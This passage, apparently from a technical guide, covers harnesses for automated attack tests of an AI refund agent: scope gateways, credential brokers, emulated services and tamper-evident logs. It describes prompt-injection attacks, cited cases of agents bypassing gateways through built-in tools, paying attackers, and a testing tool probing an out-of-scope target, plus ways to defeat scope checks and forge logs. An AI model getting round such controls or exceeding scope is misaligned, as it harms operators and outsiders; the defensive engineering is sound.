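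A gateway that checked an allowance and marked it as used in two separate steps could easily have failed these tests, so the results are evidence that the mechanism works. The tests ran on a single workstation with a mock target and scripted requests. He and Yu also identify five points at which a crash would leave the outcome or the record of it uncertain, but tested none of them. Even if an allowance is claimed only once, the request can take effect more than once, because a network can duplicate it on the way. The target has to recognise and ignore the duplicate.

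### Changes between approval and execution

Approving an exact request is useless if the software then executes a different one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From Approval to Execution*, looking at software that asks for approval before an AI agent acts. Between approval and execution, the software may save the action, reload it, copy it into a conversation record and rebuild the tool call from there. At each stage, it may pick up a value that somebody has since changed. The approval number and tool name still match, so the altered call looks approved.

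One example is a workflow tool called Lobster. One version of the software checked a workflow file and then read it again before running it, so a change made between the two readings took effect. Another version ran the copy it had already checked, and the same change had no effect. Both versions inspected the same fields, so a reviewer who only asked which fields the software checks would have rated them equally safe.

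Zhu and colleagues modelled four paths from approval to execution and tried seven repairs on each. A complete check of the final request stopped altered actions on all four paths when nothing could intervene between the check and the execution, but failed on all four when there was a gap between them. Freezing only the first stored copy worked on two paths and failed on the other two, where the software later read another value that could be changed. The researchers had predicted all 28 results from their analysis before the runs.

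Zhu and colleagues then tested five repairs on released software, and none of 60 altered actions got through. Because they repeated each alteration five times, the 60 runs represent about a dozen different alterations. They also chose the software for the purpose instead of sampling it, and most of the actions had local or simulated destinations. The analysis depends on facts that people supply about the software. When they introduced six changes to those facts, three caused the analysis to classify an unsafe repair as safe.

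An attack gateway needs to match each action exactly to its approval and accept each approval only once. Two of the weaker protections tested each lacked one of these checks. In a package called PromptSpeak, an approval that covered only the target of an action let altered content through in all five runs. An approval in the refund test should therefore cover the text of the message as well as the account. In the AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an optional signature blocked every altered action, but a caller could still submit the same signed approval twice.

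The simplest safeguard is for the gateway to store the approved request in its standard form and build the outgoing request only from that copy. It can then compare the two as the request leaves. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for payments in a web browser, by recording the recipient and amount at approval and checking them against the outgoing request.

An unchanged request can have a different effect if the system it refers to has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment on agents that check something and then act after it has changed. Rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools together reduced such errors only from 12 to 8 percent of runs. KedgeFlow instead attaches a condition to the request, such as an expected version number, and the target checks it in the same step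 as it makes the change. An operator with a private staging shop usually doesn't need this, but teams sharing one shop could interfere with each other's tests.

### Why the probability of an out-of-scope execution can be zero

Noumi and colleagues give a short argument for putting the scope check outside the model. Let *a* be an action the model proposes, target(*a*) the system it would affect, and *D* the set of systems in scope. A fixed rule *g* gives *g*(*a*) = 1 if target(*a*) is in *D*, and 0 otherwise. The software executes *a* only if *g*(*a*) = 1, so every executed action has its target in *D*, and the probability of an out-of-scope execution is zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the model chooses its proposals, so it applies equally to a careful model, a confused one and one under an attacker's control. It also holds if *g* checks the account and the type of action as well,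 as it would in the refund test.

An instruction in the model's prompt does not give this result. Noumi and colleagues list three reasons why a model may propose out-of-scope actions despite the instruction: chance variation in its output, long sessions in which earlier material drops out of its working memory, and hostile text that it reads during the test. An operator who relied on a prompt would have to estimate how often this happens, which depends heavily on the task. *ScopeBench* (2026) measures how often security agents overstep on tasks where they can reach their goal only by leaving the scope. It describes its rates as an upper bound for tasks where the agent could also reach its goal within scope.

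The argument is deductive and rests on no measurements. Noumi and colleagues built their own testing platform but report no trials of its scope check. Whether the conclusion applies to a given system depends on four premises.

The first is complete mediation. Suppose the staging shop has a public contact form that the generator's machine can reach. A message sent through the form never passes through *g*, so the result doesn't cover it. In tests of *aiAuthZ* with two agent products, the model similarly bypassed the gateway by using the products' built-in tools for the sensitive action when those tools remained switched on. KedgeFlow's target refused He and Yu's three bypass attempts, but they note that a real installation would need an inventory of every program that can change the target.

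The rule must also be correct. An operator with several staging servers might allow every address that ends in the shop's domain name. The live shop's address ends the same way, so *g* would return 1 for a message to the live agent, which pays out real money. To demonstrate this kind of failure, He and Yu gave their gateway an overly permissive policy. A harmful action then received a valid approval and took effect, even though every check worked as designed.

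The argument also depends on the gateway having the true destination. In the argument, target(*a*) is the system that the action actually affects, but a gateway has only the result of its own lookup. Suppose an engineer has pointed the staging shop's name at the live server for a demonstration. A gateway that checks only the name will approve the message, and the live shop will receive it.

Finally, the untrusted side must not be able to alter the rule. If the scope is a file in a folder that a worker can write to, a program running there can add the live shop to it, and the next proposal for the live shop would pass. If the gateway accepted a field saying that the operator had extended the scope, the generator could change the rule simply by filling in that field. KedgeFlow ignores approvals that come from the agent, and in He and Yu's tests, a forged administrator's approval produced no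 grant.

The notation also applies only if *g* examines the same action that the software executes, so the request must stay fixed after approval.

The operator's remaining risk is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each of these assumptions is false. These chances depend partly on the generator. A capable and hostile model might look for the open contact form, which a well-behaved one might never come across. Noumi and colleagues suggest that the checking code could be small enough to be mathematically proven correct. Such a proof would cover mistakes in the code but wouldn't reveal that the operator had listed the wrong server.

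### How much the blocking tests add

*aiAuthZ* reports an experiment that appears to confirm the argument. It tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on documented failures of AI agents in a live environment. Each model faced each scenario five times, and a single dangerous tool call in the five runs counted as an attempt. Refusal rates ranged from 38 percent to 100 percent, the latter for Fable 5. This range excludes Qwen3 Max, which refused one of the four scenarios it completed and could not complete the other four because of its provider's usage limits. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half of the scenarios. The models made 44 attempts in total, and none reached a tool with the gateway in place.

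The result of zero follows almost entirely from the policy. The experiment identified the caller to the gateway as a non-owner, and every scenario required a tool that the policy reserved for the owner, so a model that attempted all eight attacks would have produced the same result. *aiAuthZ* concedes this and claims only that the outcome is identical for every model, however much their refusal rates differ. That claim is fair, and the experiment also confirms that the code applies its policy. But the experiment can't show that the policy is good, because no scenario involved a harmful action that the policy allowed.

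Another comparison in *aiAuthZ* shows why a gateway should check who made a request. The full gateway blocked all nine cases, while a version that checked only what the request contained blocked four. In the other five, somebody falsely claimed the owner's authority. The comparison uses simplified versions of rival designs, so it is weak evidence about those products. It does suggest that operators who run several tests through one gateway should identify each generator from its connection, never from its proposal. Otherwise one generator could claim the scope of another.

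The gateway interfered with legitimate work on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks while attackers plant instructions in what they read. The policy allowed payments only to known payees. Two models each faced 20 combinations of a task and an attack. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including two attempts to change a password. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and both models' scores on tasks without an attack fell from 100 to 80 percent. One blocked payment could lower the scores that much only if there were very few such tasks. No attack met the benchmark's criteria for success even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. As *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, any system with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

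If a rule in an attack gateway blocks valid attacks, the test misses weaknesses and the target looks safer than it is. A high block rate could be a sign of this problem. Operators should therefore check a sample of refused proposals to see whether the scope excluded them.

### Harm through the target's own tools

The scope argument covers only what the gateway delivers, not what the target agent does next. When the agent sends an email or makes a payment, it uses its own tools and credentials, and the request doesn't pass through the gateway. A message can therefore be in scope and still cause the agent to pay a stranger.

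This is often what the test is meant to provoke. In examples from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, agents sent confidential customer data to an attacker and transferred money to an attacker's account. Attacks succeeded more than 25 percent of the time even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested. The researchers had already refined those attacks on another agent, so the rate doesn't describe everyday use. Still, an operator running hundreds of attacks should expect some to work.

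Stopping the test at the first sign of trouble wouldn't prevent the harm. Agents built with two of the frameworks in *DTap*, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it, so any money involved would be gone before a monitor read the refusal.

The operator therefore needs a second boundary, around the target, so that the test can record the effects of the target's actions without anyone outside being affected. This boundary consists mainly of emulated services, which behave like the real ones but change nothing outside the test. *DTap* has more than 50, including imitations of PayPal, Gmail and Slack. For GreyZone, the benchmark of agent applications from the previous section, Zhou and colleagues connect a financial trading agent to a simulated trading system, where its orders change the positions in a pretend account.

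Messages to arbitrary addresses need a local receiver, which accepts whatever the agent sends and keeps it on the test machine. Zhou and colleagues use one for email, together with a Gmail emulator. The agent gets the usual confirmation that its email was sent, so it carries on, and the oracle can check the email for leaked data.

The environment must also be resettable, because an attack can change stored data and influence later attempts. If an attack in the refund test succeeds on the fortieth attempt, the shop will mark that order as refunded. The agent may then refuse every later request for that order only because it has already been refunded, and the test would count those refusals as successful defences. Zhou and colleagues restore their online shop from a prepared snapshot between runs, and *DTap* can return each of its services to any saved state.

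The target should not be able to reach anything else, usually with the exception of its language model, which often runs on another company's servers. Sending the agent's conversations to that model takes them outside the test environment, so the staging shop should contain invented customer records rather than copies of real ones.

Emulation can make the results less accurate. A real payment company might reject a suspicious refund that the emulator accepts, which would make the test exaggerate the danger. If the emulator lacks a feature, the test could also miss an attack that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues limit this problem by running the original application and replacing only the outside services it depends on. An operator can do the same, then check any serious finding against the payment company's own test system, if it offers one.

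### Three proposals in the refund test

Suppose the refund agent can also email receipts to customers. The following three proposals all name the test account and request the permitted operation, sending a customer message.

| Step | Asks for 350 euros, citing a manager's approval | Adds a message to conversation 8812 | Asks for the receipt to go to an accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and standard form | Passes | Passes | Passes |
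| Real destination | Staging shop, test account | Staging shop, another customer's conversation | Staging shop, test account |
| Scope | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Budget | Uses one of 500 attempts | Counts towards the limit on refusals | Uses one of 500 attempts |
| Delivery | Once | None | Once |
| Possible effect | A test refund above the limit | None | An email to an outsider |

The gateway allows the message about the manager, even though its claim is false, because false claims are part of what the shop wants to test. If the agent pays 350 euros, the payment appears only in the staging ledger.

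The proposal for conversation 8812 looks just as ordinary, since its account field contains the correct test account. The gateway refuses it because a lookup shows that the conversation belongs to a different customer. A gateway that checked only the account field would have delivered the message into that customer's conversation. The generator, which may have made up the conversation number, receives a short refusal code and can resubmit the message in a conversation of its own.

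The request about the accountant rightly passes every check, because a customer could plausibly send it and the shop needs to know whether its agent would email order details to an address it can't verify. If the staging copy still has a working connection to the shop's real mail server, the agent may send those details to a stranger. If the staging shop also contains copies of real orders and the agent attaches the wrong one, the test causes a real data leak. The gateway can't prevent this by blocking messages that contain email addresses, because that would also block the attack the shop wants to try. A local mail receiver keeps the email on the test machine, where the oracle can read the recipient's address and the attached order.

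## Keeping credentials away from the generator

The credential broker adds the test account's login only after the gateway approves a request, so the generator can have a message delivered without being able to log in. Anthropic, which puts similar barriers around its own agents, explains that a credential can't leak from a sandbox it never enters, whether because of a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to do its task.

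### The secrets in a test

The test account's login is one of several secrets in the refund test. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that agent systems still handle secrets without standard practices, so an operator should begin by listing the test's secrets. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) recommend recording each credential's owner, environment, provider, type, permissions and expiry, how sensitive its data is, and how to replace it.

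| Secret | What it is for | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test account's login | Sending customer messages | Credential broker |
| Administrator key for the staging shop | Resetting orders between attempts | A separate reset program |
| Read-only key for the payment ledger | Looking for refunds | Oracle |
| Payment key for the staging shop | Paying refunds | Target |
| Refund agent's language-model key | Running the agent | Target |
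| Generator's language-model key | Inventing attacks | A proxy next to the generator |
| Key that signs the scope | Authorising the test | The shop's owner, outside the test system |
| Key that signs the log | Making changes to the log detectable | Recorder |

The administrator key should be stored outside the broker. The broker attaches credentials to the generator's requests, so if it also held the administrator key, one configuration error could attach that key to a request.

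The generator's model key needs different treatment, because the generator calls its model constantly and the gateway doesn't approve each call. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare AI agents that puts a small proxy next to each agent. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the key. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

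That proxy also holds the agent's other credentials, including those for GitHub and Google's cloud. An attack test should keep the model key separate from other credentials. If the generator's model proxy also held the shop's login, the generator might reach the shop through that proxy and bypass the gateway. The model key should also have a spending limit, since a misled generator can still run up a bill.

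Whoever holds the key that signs the scope can authorise a test. Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, points out that anyone who can check a signature made with a shared secret can also forge one. He recommends that the client keep a private signing key and give the testing software only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A compromised gateway then can't forge a wider scope.

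A tool that checks its authorisation could still ignore the scope. Dos Santos tested his own tool, NeuroSploit, which currently uses a shared secret. NeuroSploit rejected altered authorisations and flagged expired ones, but it began examining the main target even though that target was outside the authorisation.

### From a placeholder to a delivered request

Before the test, the operator has to get each secret into the broker without showing it to a model. Kenney and colleagues warn that a key pasted into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memories and generated code. The agent software OpenClaw avoids this by using a separate prompt. OpenClaw's *Secrets* explains that the agent names the credential it needs, the user types the value into the prompt, and the software stores it, so the agent learns only that the entry exists.

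During the test, the generator refers to the login by a placeholder, such as "test-customer-login", which is useless outside the broker. The gateway checks that the proposal is within scope and that the placeholder may be used with the requested operation and destination. Without the second check, the generator could have the shop's login sent to a stranger's server. joe-b-security (2026), a developer who built a broker for a coding agent, applies this kind of restriction by tying each secret to a single domain.

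After approval, the broker obtains a short-lived credential, if the target can issue one, and attaches it to the outgoing request. The gateway sends the request, removes any secrets from the response and returns the rest to the generator.

Where the broker swaps the placeholder for the secret matters more than the placeholder itself. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes placeholders that a script replaces when it runs a command. AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary", because an agent with a command line or access to AWS may be able to request the secret directly. The small open-source tool secretsh also inserts secrets into commands, and according to its documentation, the program that receives a secret can see it.

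In an attack test, the worker should hold no secrets, so the broker should add the credential only after the request has left the worker. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a commercial service with a similar split, in which the software that calls the model runs separately from the sandbox that executes code, and credentials stay outside the sandbox.

Some connections have no convenient place to attach a credential. For remote logins over SSH, *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes that the broker carry out the permitted action itself and return the result. The agent can request one narrow action but never has its own login session. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype and set out a plan to evaluate it.

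### Removing secrets from the response

The target receives the credential with every request, so it can send the credential back. An error page may include the request that caused it, and a hostile target may return the login deliberately. The target can also create new secrets, such as a session cookie that the staging shop issues when the broker logs in. That cookie may work for weeks after the broker's credential has expired.

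One defence is to search the response for known secrets. The broker built by joe-b-security filters a command's output before it enters the agent's history. secretsh replaces secrets in a program's output with a label, but doesn't check files that the program writes. A search for exact values also misses secrets that come back in a changed form and cookies that the target has just created.

It is safer for the gateway to build a new response containing only what the generator needs. In the refund test, the generator needs the text of the agent's reply and the oracle's verdict. Kenney and colleagues advise removing from logs any login headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and links that grant access. The new response would omit all of these. As a second precaution, the gateway can search the reply text for the test account's token.

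The filter shouldn't remove the dummy secrets the operator planted for the agent to protect. If the agent reveals one, the test has found a weakness, and the generator needs the response to identify which approach worked. The oracle should also check the unfiltered response, because the filter could remove evidence of a leak.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes credentials that would make this filtering less critical. Agents would have keys that stay inside hardware, with a different key for each service, like the passkeys people use instead of passwords. The target would receive proof that the sender has the key, but not the key itself, so it could not send the key back. However, the target has to support such a scheme, and an existing staging shop probably issues ordinary tokens that work for anyone with a copy.

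### Three measures against bypass

A broker is useful only if the generator can't get the same access another way. Two agent products bypassed the *aiAuthZ* gateway through their built-in tools. The paper offers three countermeasures, ranked from weakest to strongest.

The weakest is a configuration check, a program that scans the settings of common agent products and reports a failure if built-in tools for files, web access or running commands are still switched on alongside the gateway. In a trial, it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools. The check finds a known kind of mistake, but it can't stop an agent from exploiting a mistake that it missed or that was introduced later. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends running it regularly.

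The agent also runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and it has no access to the host machine's files. A built-in tool that avoids the gateway can still run, but it can't reach anything outside the network.

*aiAuthZ* ranks the credential broker highest because it withholds the credentials a bypass would need. If secrets exist only on the gateway, a tool that escapes both other measures may reach the shop's login page but has no credentials to log in with. The broker therefore still protects the account if the operator leaves a network route open, which would defeat the network measure.

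This ranking holds only for systems that require a credential. Anyone can send messages through the staging shop's public contact form, so only the restricted network would protect it, even if the test account's login is kept secret. The project by joe-b-security will not start with a secrets file unless the network block is on, because the model could otherwise contact the outside service directly.

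The strongest measure, a broker that forwards approved calls and fills in the secrets, is optional in *aiAuthZ*. By default, the gateway only answers whether a call is allowed, and the agent's own software then makes the call, for which it may need the credential. An attack gateway needs the broker. *aiAuthZ* reports no experiment that tests the broker separately, so the argument for ranking it first is logical rather than empirical.

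### Credentials that depend on a certificate

A broker that hands out the same login for every approved request still relies on the gateway to keep each request within bounds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure, in which each credential is tied to one approved action. The system complements the single-use approvals of their KedgeFlow gateway.

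An admission service first examines the agent's proposal. If it approves the proposal, it signs a certificate that specifies the operation, the resource and the exact parameters. The certificate also includes the state of the system at that moment, a period of validity, the policy version, a revocation number and a single-use code. The cloud provider wouldn't accept this certificate as a credential. The agent's software presents it to the broker, which alone can obtain credentials for making changes.

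The broker issues a credential only if eight conditions hold:

*V* = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scope

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the action stops if any condition fails. The signature must be genuine, the request must match the certificate, and the certificate must still be valid. The policy version and the revocation number must be current. Drift, the difference between the recorded state and the present one, must stay within a set tolerance. The replay condition requires that nobody has used the code before.

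The scope condition requires a way to enforce the limits in the certificate. Suppose an agent has approval to open one network port to one range of addresses. The cloud provider's permission system can restrict a credential to that type of change on that firewall, but may be unable to restrict it to that port. The request must then pass through the broker's proxy, which checks the port number. If neither the provider nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker issues no credential.

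The staging shop would probably need such a proxy too. Its login system may be able to restrict a token to the test account but not to sending messages, let alone to one message. The gateway can act as the proxy because it already builds the outgoing request from the approved copy, and the token should never leave the trusted side.

Credentials in He and Yu's system last 60 seconds for Kubernetes, which runs containers, and 900 seconds for AWS, which they say is the shortest period AWS allows. An administrator withdraws outstanding certificates by raising the revocation number. The brokers check this number every five seconds and refuse all requests if they can't reach the service that stores it. In tests, every broker was rejecting old certificates within 5.2 seconds.

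That figure applies only to credentials the broker hasn't yet issued. An AWS credential issued just before the change could remain usable for almost 15 minutes, subject to any limits AWS and the proxy enforce.

The prototype also rejected every request in 1,000 simulated cases of each of nine kinds of failure and attack, including altered requests and reused certificates. Those tests confirm that the checks work when a request goes through the broker. He and Yu's security proof assumes that the target rejects changes from anyone but the broker and that no agent has a credential of its own. The broker doesn't check whether an action is wise, so it will carry out a harmful one if the admission service certifies it.

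### A test of a commercial vault

Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could find a credential that a broker was using on its behalf. They ran two experiments on Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026, using their own account. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product.

Code in the product's sandbox receives the name of a connector, which is a stored link to one outside service. The vault adds the credential to requests sent to that service's address. One experiment used a GitHub connector, and the other used a connector for FRED, an economic database. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

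The tests checked that the credential worked where it should and was absent everywhere else. They included a request to GitHub that had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing but would also be useless. They also included requests to unrelated services that must not receive the credential. Three of those services repeat back whatever they receive, so a leaked login would have appeared in their responses.

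All 16 security probes gave the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded although the code contained no credential. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables (settings that programs can read) looked like a secret, and the 12 usual places for credential files were empty. The three echo services returned no login, and OpenAI's service returned a missing-authentication error. Requests for the sandbox's own cloud identity, which could have served as an alternative credential, timed out.

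The FRED connector failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault's settings placed it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a configuration error, and it doesn't reduce the 16 out of 16.

The evidence from the searches for credential files and cloud identities is weaker because those searches took place only in the FRED experiment, where no successful request showed that the vault was supplying a credential. The GitHub experiment repeated the search of the environment variables and some of the requests to unrelated services, so those results are stronger.

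The experiment also used only a few fixed probes, with no repeated trials and no adversary looking for a way around the vault. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects or a configured service that had turned hostile. The hostile service matters most for an attack test, because the test's target receives the real login and may be hostile. The experiment is good evidence that this vault kept a working GitHub credential out of the places examined, but not about what happens when the service sends the credential back.

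### What an approved request can do with the key

Hiding a key from the generator doesn't reduce what the key permits, so the generator can still cause any permitted action if the gateway approves the request. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

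Suppose the staging shop also has a form that lets customers claim small refunds without talking to the agent. The operator adds the form to the scope but forgets to restrict it to the test account's orders. The customer key can claim refunds only on the test account's own orders, up to 200 euros in total. The administrator key can refund any order and change the shop's settings. The gateway approves all the requests below, the third because of another error in the scope.

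| Approved request | With the administrator key | With the test-customer key |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 150 euros on the test account's order | The shop pays | The shop pays |
| Refund 5,000 euros on another customer's order | The shop pays | The shop refuses |
| Raise the refund agent's limit to 10,000 euros | The shop changes the limit | The shop refuses |
| Send a message asking the agent for 350 euros | The agent may pay | The agent may pay |

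If the gateway uses the administrator key, every mistake in the scope takes effect, and the gateway becomes the confused deputy described at the start. If it uses the customer key instead, the shop makes its own check and catches both mistakes. The limit has to apply to the total refunded, because 500 attempts could pay out 100,000 euros if it applied to each refund separately.

The limit must not apply to the refund agent's own payment tool, because the test is meant to show whether the agent will use its own credentials to make the payment in the last request. If the payment system blocked everything above 200 euros, the ledger would show no refund even if the agent had tried to pay 350, and the oracle would record a failed attack.

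The administrator key could also spoil the result. If the refund agent can see that the sender is an administrator, it may reasonably pay more than it would to a customer, and testers would record a weakness that no customer could exploit.

A test login that works only on the staging copy gives further protection, because the live shop will reject it if a typing error puts the live shop's address in the scope. The operator should therefore create the test account only on the staging copy and never copy a working login from the live system.

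A narrow key can still be misused within its limits. *aiAuthZ* notes that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a harmful result. For example, the generator could fill the test account's conversation history with misleading messages, which would distort later attempts unless the operator resets the shop.

### Credentials found during a test

The target may reveal a credential that wasn't in the inventory. Pasquini and colleagues found other organisations' passwords in the logs of some attack tools, and a refund agent could similarly quote a key from an internal note. A penetration-testing agent would often try such a key immediately, because its task is to get further into the system, but the key may belong to somebody who never agreed to the test.

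Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies of AI penetration testing from 2025 and 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, they found that agents often use outdated information or assign a credential to the wrong system or identity. They recommend recording five facts before an agent tries a credential. For a key to a courier company's service that the refund agent reveals, the record might look like this:

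| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | The agent's seventh reply in conversation 31 |
| Owner | The courier company |
| Permitted target | None |
| Expiry | Unknown |
| Authorised method of validation | The shop asks the courier company whether the key is genuine |

The shop can authorise attacks on its own staging copy but not on the courier company, so the generator must not try the key. The leak is already a finding, and the courier company can confirm whether the key works without anybody logging in. Comparing the key with the operator's list of planted dummies shows whether it is one of them.

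If the owner permits a trial, the operator can put the key in the broker under a new placeholder, with one permitted target, an expiry time and a limit on attempts. Repeated failed logins could lock the owner out of the account, which is one of the risks the review recommends measuring in tests.

The separated design stops the generator from using the key but can't erase what the generator has already read. By the time the operator notices, the key may be in the generator's notes and on the servers of the company that runs its model. The gateway can hold back replies containing strings that look like keys, but this filter will miss unfamiliar formats. The owner of a genuine key should therefore replace it, even if nobody used it.

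### Ending access after the test

Short-lived credentials expire on their own, but several secrets in the inventory don't. The operator should first stop the broker from issuing new credentials and then cancel those still in use. If the operator cancelled them first, the generator could obtain a new credential before the broker stopped issuing them.

A credential issued at the last moment can remain valid after approval is withdrawn, as He and Yu's AWS credentials can. In the refund test, the operator controls the shop and can disable the test account and cancel its sessions without waiting for the credential to expire. Cancelling the sessions matters because a cookie may keep working after the account's password changes.

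The operator then replaces the long-lived secrets that the test used, starting with the staging administrator key and the generator's model key. The operator can also discard the recorder's private signing key, but auditors will need the matching public key to check the old log. The scope's authorisation should have an expiry date, so that nobody can use it to start another test.

Leaked secrets often keep working long after they are exposed, as earlier research cited by Kenney and colleagues found for many keys that owners had published in public code. A broker makes a break-in more damaging because it keeps many secrets in one place. In 2024, the AI hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there, and advised those affected to replace them. Its announcement didn't establish that the intruders had taken every secret.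 An operator whose broker has been broken into is in the same position, and should replace every secret the broker held without waiting for proof of theft.

Finally, the operator should try each old credential on its own service and confirm that the service rejects it. The review of 111 studies recommends similar checks of everything else an agent has changed, including files, permissions and scheduled tasks. A scheduled task left on the staging shop could still have access after every login from the test has expired.

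## Recording the test and deciding whether an attack succeeded

The gateway and the broker limit what can happen during a test. The conclusions the operator can draw afterwards depend on the recorder and the oracle.

### What the recorder captures

Suppose attempt 41 in the refund test is a message claiming that a manager has approved a payment of 350 euros. The recorder should keep enough information for an outsider to work out what happened without asking the generator or the refund agent.

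| Record | Entry for attempt 41 | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The message as the generator submitted it | Whether the gateway changed it |
| Gateway decision | Approval, with the version of the scope | Whether the gateway applied the right rule |
| Exact bytes delivered | The full request, with a placeholder for the login | What the agent received |
| Target's tool calls | An order lookup and a payment request, with their results | What the agent did or tried to do |
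| State before and after | Two copies of the payment ledger | Whether money moved |
| Software versions | Agent, models, gateway, emulated services | Whether a fault found later affects the result |
| Network configuration | The addresses each component could reach | Whether another route to the shop existed |

Each tool call needs one log entry for the request and another for the result. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs security incidents from agents' logs. The system treats a request only as evidence that the agent attempted an action. A result with the same call number shows whether the action ran, failed or was blocked. If the result is missing, the system doesn't assume that the action took place. In the refund test, the request would therefore show an attempted overpayment even if the payment service declined it.

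A commentary in SC Media recommends that every evaluation leave a dated record of the test software's version, the network policy, the list of targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. If somebody discovers a fault months later, the operator can then look up which tests used the faulty configuration. The recorder should log the network rules actually in force, because they may differ from the intended ones. In one test that SC Media describes, the model had internet access although its instructions said it had none.

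Storage is rarely a reason to leave something out of the record. The evidence that Ying and colleagues kept for a typical run took up 30 to 113 kilobytes, depending on the agent software. Even at 113 kilobytes each, 500 attempts would need less than 60 megabytes.

### Writing the decision before the delivery

The recorder should store the decision before the gateway delivers the message. If the gateway delivered a message and crashed before logging it, the agent could make a refund that nobody could trace to an attempt. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents that writes an authorisation record before each permitted operation and a second record with the result afterwards. If the broker can't write the first record, the operation doesn't run.

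A crash between the two records leaves an approval without a result, which shows the auditor where evidence is missing. If the broker can't write the second record, it reports the failure but can't undo the effect. In its speed measurements, the broker in *Names Are Not Objects* held new records in memory before saving them to disk, as software often does, so a crash could have erased records it had already accepted. An attack gateway sends few enough messages that it can wait for each record to be saved to disk.

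The decision and its record should also come from the same data. *AgentCap* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, creates both in the same branch of the program, using the same values for the agent, the permission and the reason. A logging routine that reconstructed these details later could get them wrong, or a programmer could forget to call it. *AgentCap* also puts the record's identifier into the signed permission. In the refund test, each approval could contain the number of its log entry, so that no delivery could go out without a log entry.

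A log of decisions alone isn't enough for a test. The audit log in *Faramesh* (2026), another control system for agents, proves that an authorisation preceded each action but deliberately excludes tool calls and their effects. For attempt 41, such a log would show that the gateway rightly allowed the message but not whether the agent paid.

### Who may write to the log

Neither the generator nor the target should be able to write to the log. A generator with write access could delete its refused proposals or record a success that never happened, and a hostile target could remove evidence of a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

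An agent program's record of its own run can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 such records and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 27 of which lacked one or more tool calls. Of the 33, 31 came from a single program, SWE-agent, so the rate is weak evidence about agent software in general.

The recorder should therefore observe the traffic directly. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, assign this job to the trusted software that runs an agent, which computes and signs a digest of the exact bytes the agent releases. The agent has no signing key and can't fill in any of the signed fields. If the trusted software works as intended, the signature shows which bytes left the system, but not whether they were harmless.

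The log still includes text from the generator and the target, because the test is about that text. The recorder itself has to label the source of the text and store it as data. If the refund agent keeps its own activity log, the recorder can save a copy as the agent's account of events, separate from what the recorder observed.

### Chaining the entries

Keeping the generator and the target out doesn't protect the log from someone who gets into the recorder's storage later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, which computes short digests like those of the gateway's requests. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. For each entry *e*ᵢ, the recorder computes

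*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each digest therefore depends on its own entry and on all the entries before it. The chain starts from an agreed value, *h*₀.

Here are three entries for attempt 41, with invented four-character digests; real digests are much longer. The last column shows the chain recalculated after somebody changed the refund in the second entry from 350 to 150 euros.

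| Entry | Original content | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Gateway approves the message | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| *e*₂ | Ledger shows a refund of 350 euros | a93b | 5d20 |
| *e*₃ | Oracle reports a violation | e604 | 18f7 |

If the intruder changes only the text of *e*₂, an auditor who recalculates its digest gets 5d20 but finds a93b in the log. If the intruder also replaces a93b with 5d20, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because that entry's stored digest was computed from a93b.

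Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the remaining digests. With the third digest changed to 18f7, the altered log passes the same checks as the original. The intruder could change the oracle's verdict in *e*₃ at the same time. The chain proves only that the entries are consistent with each other, which can also be true of a forged log.

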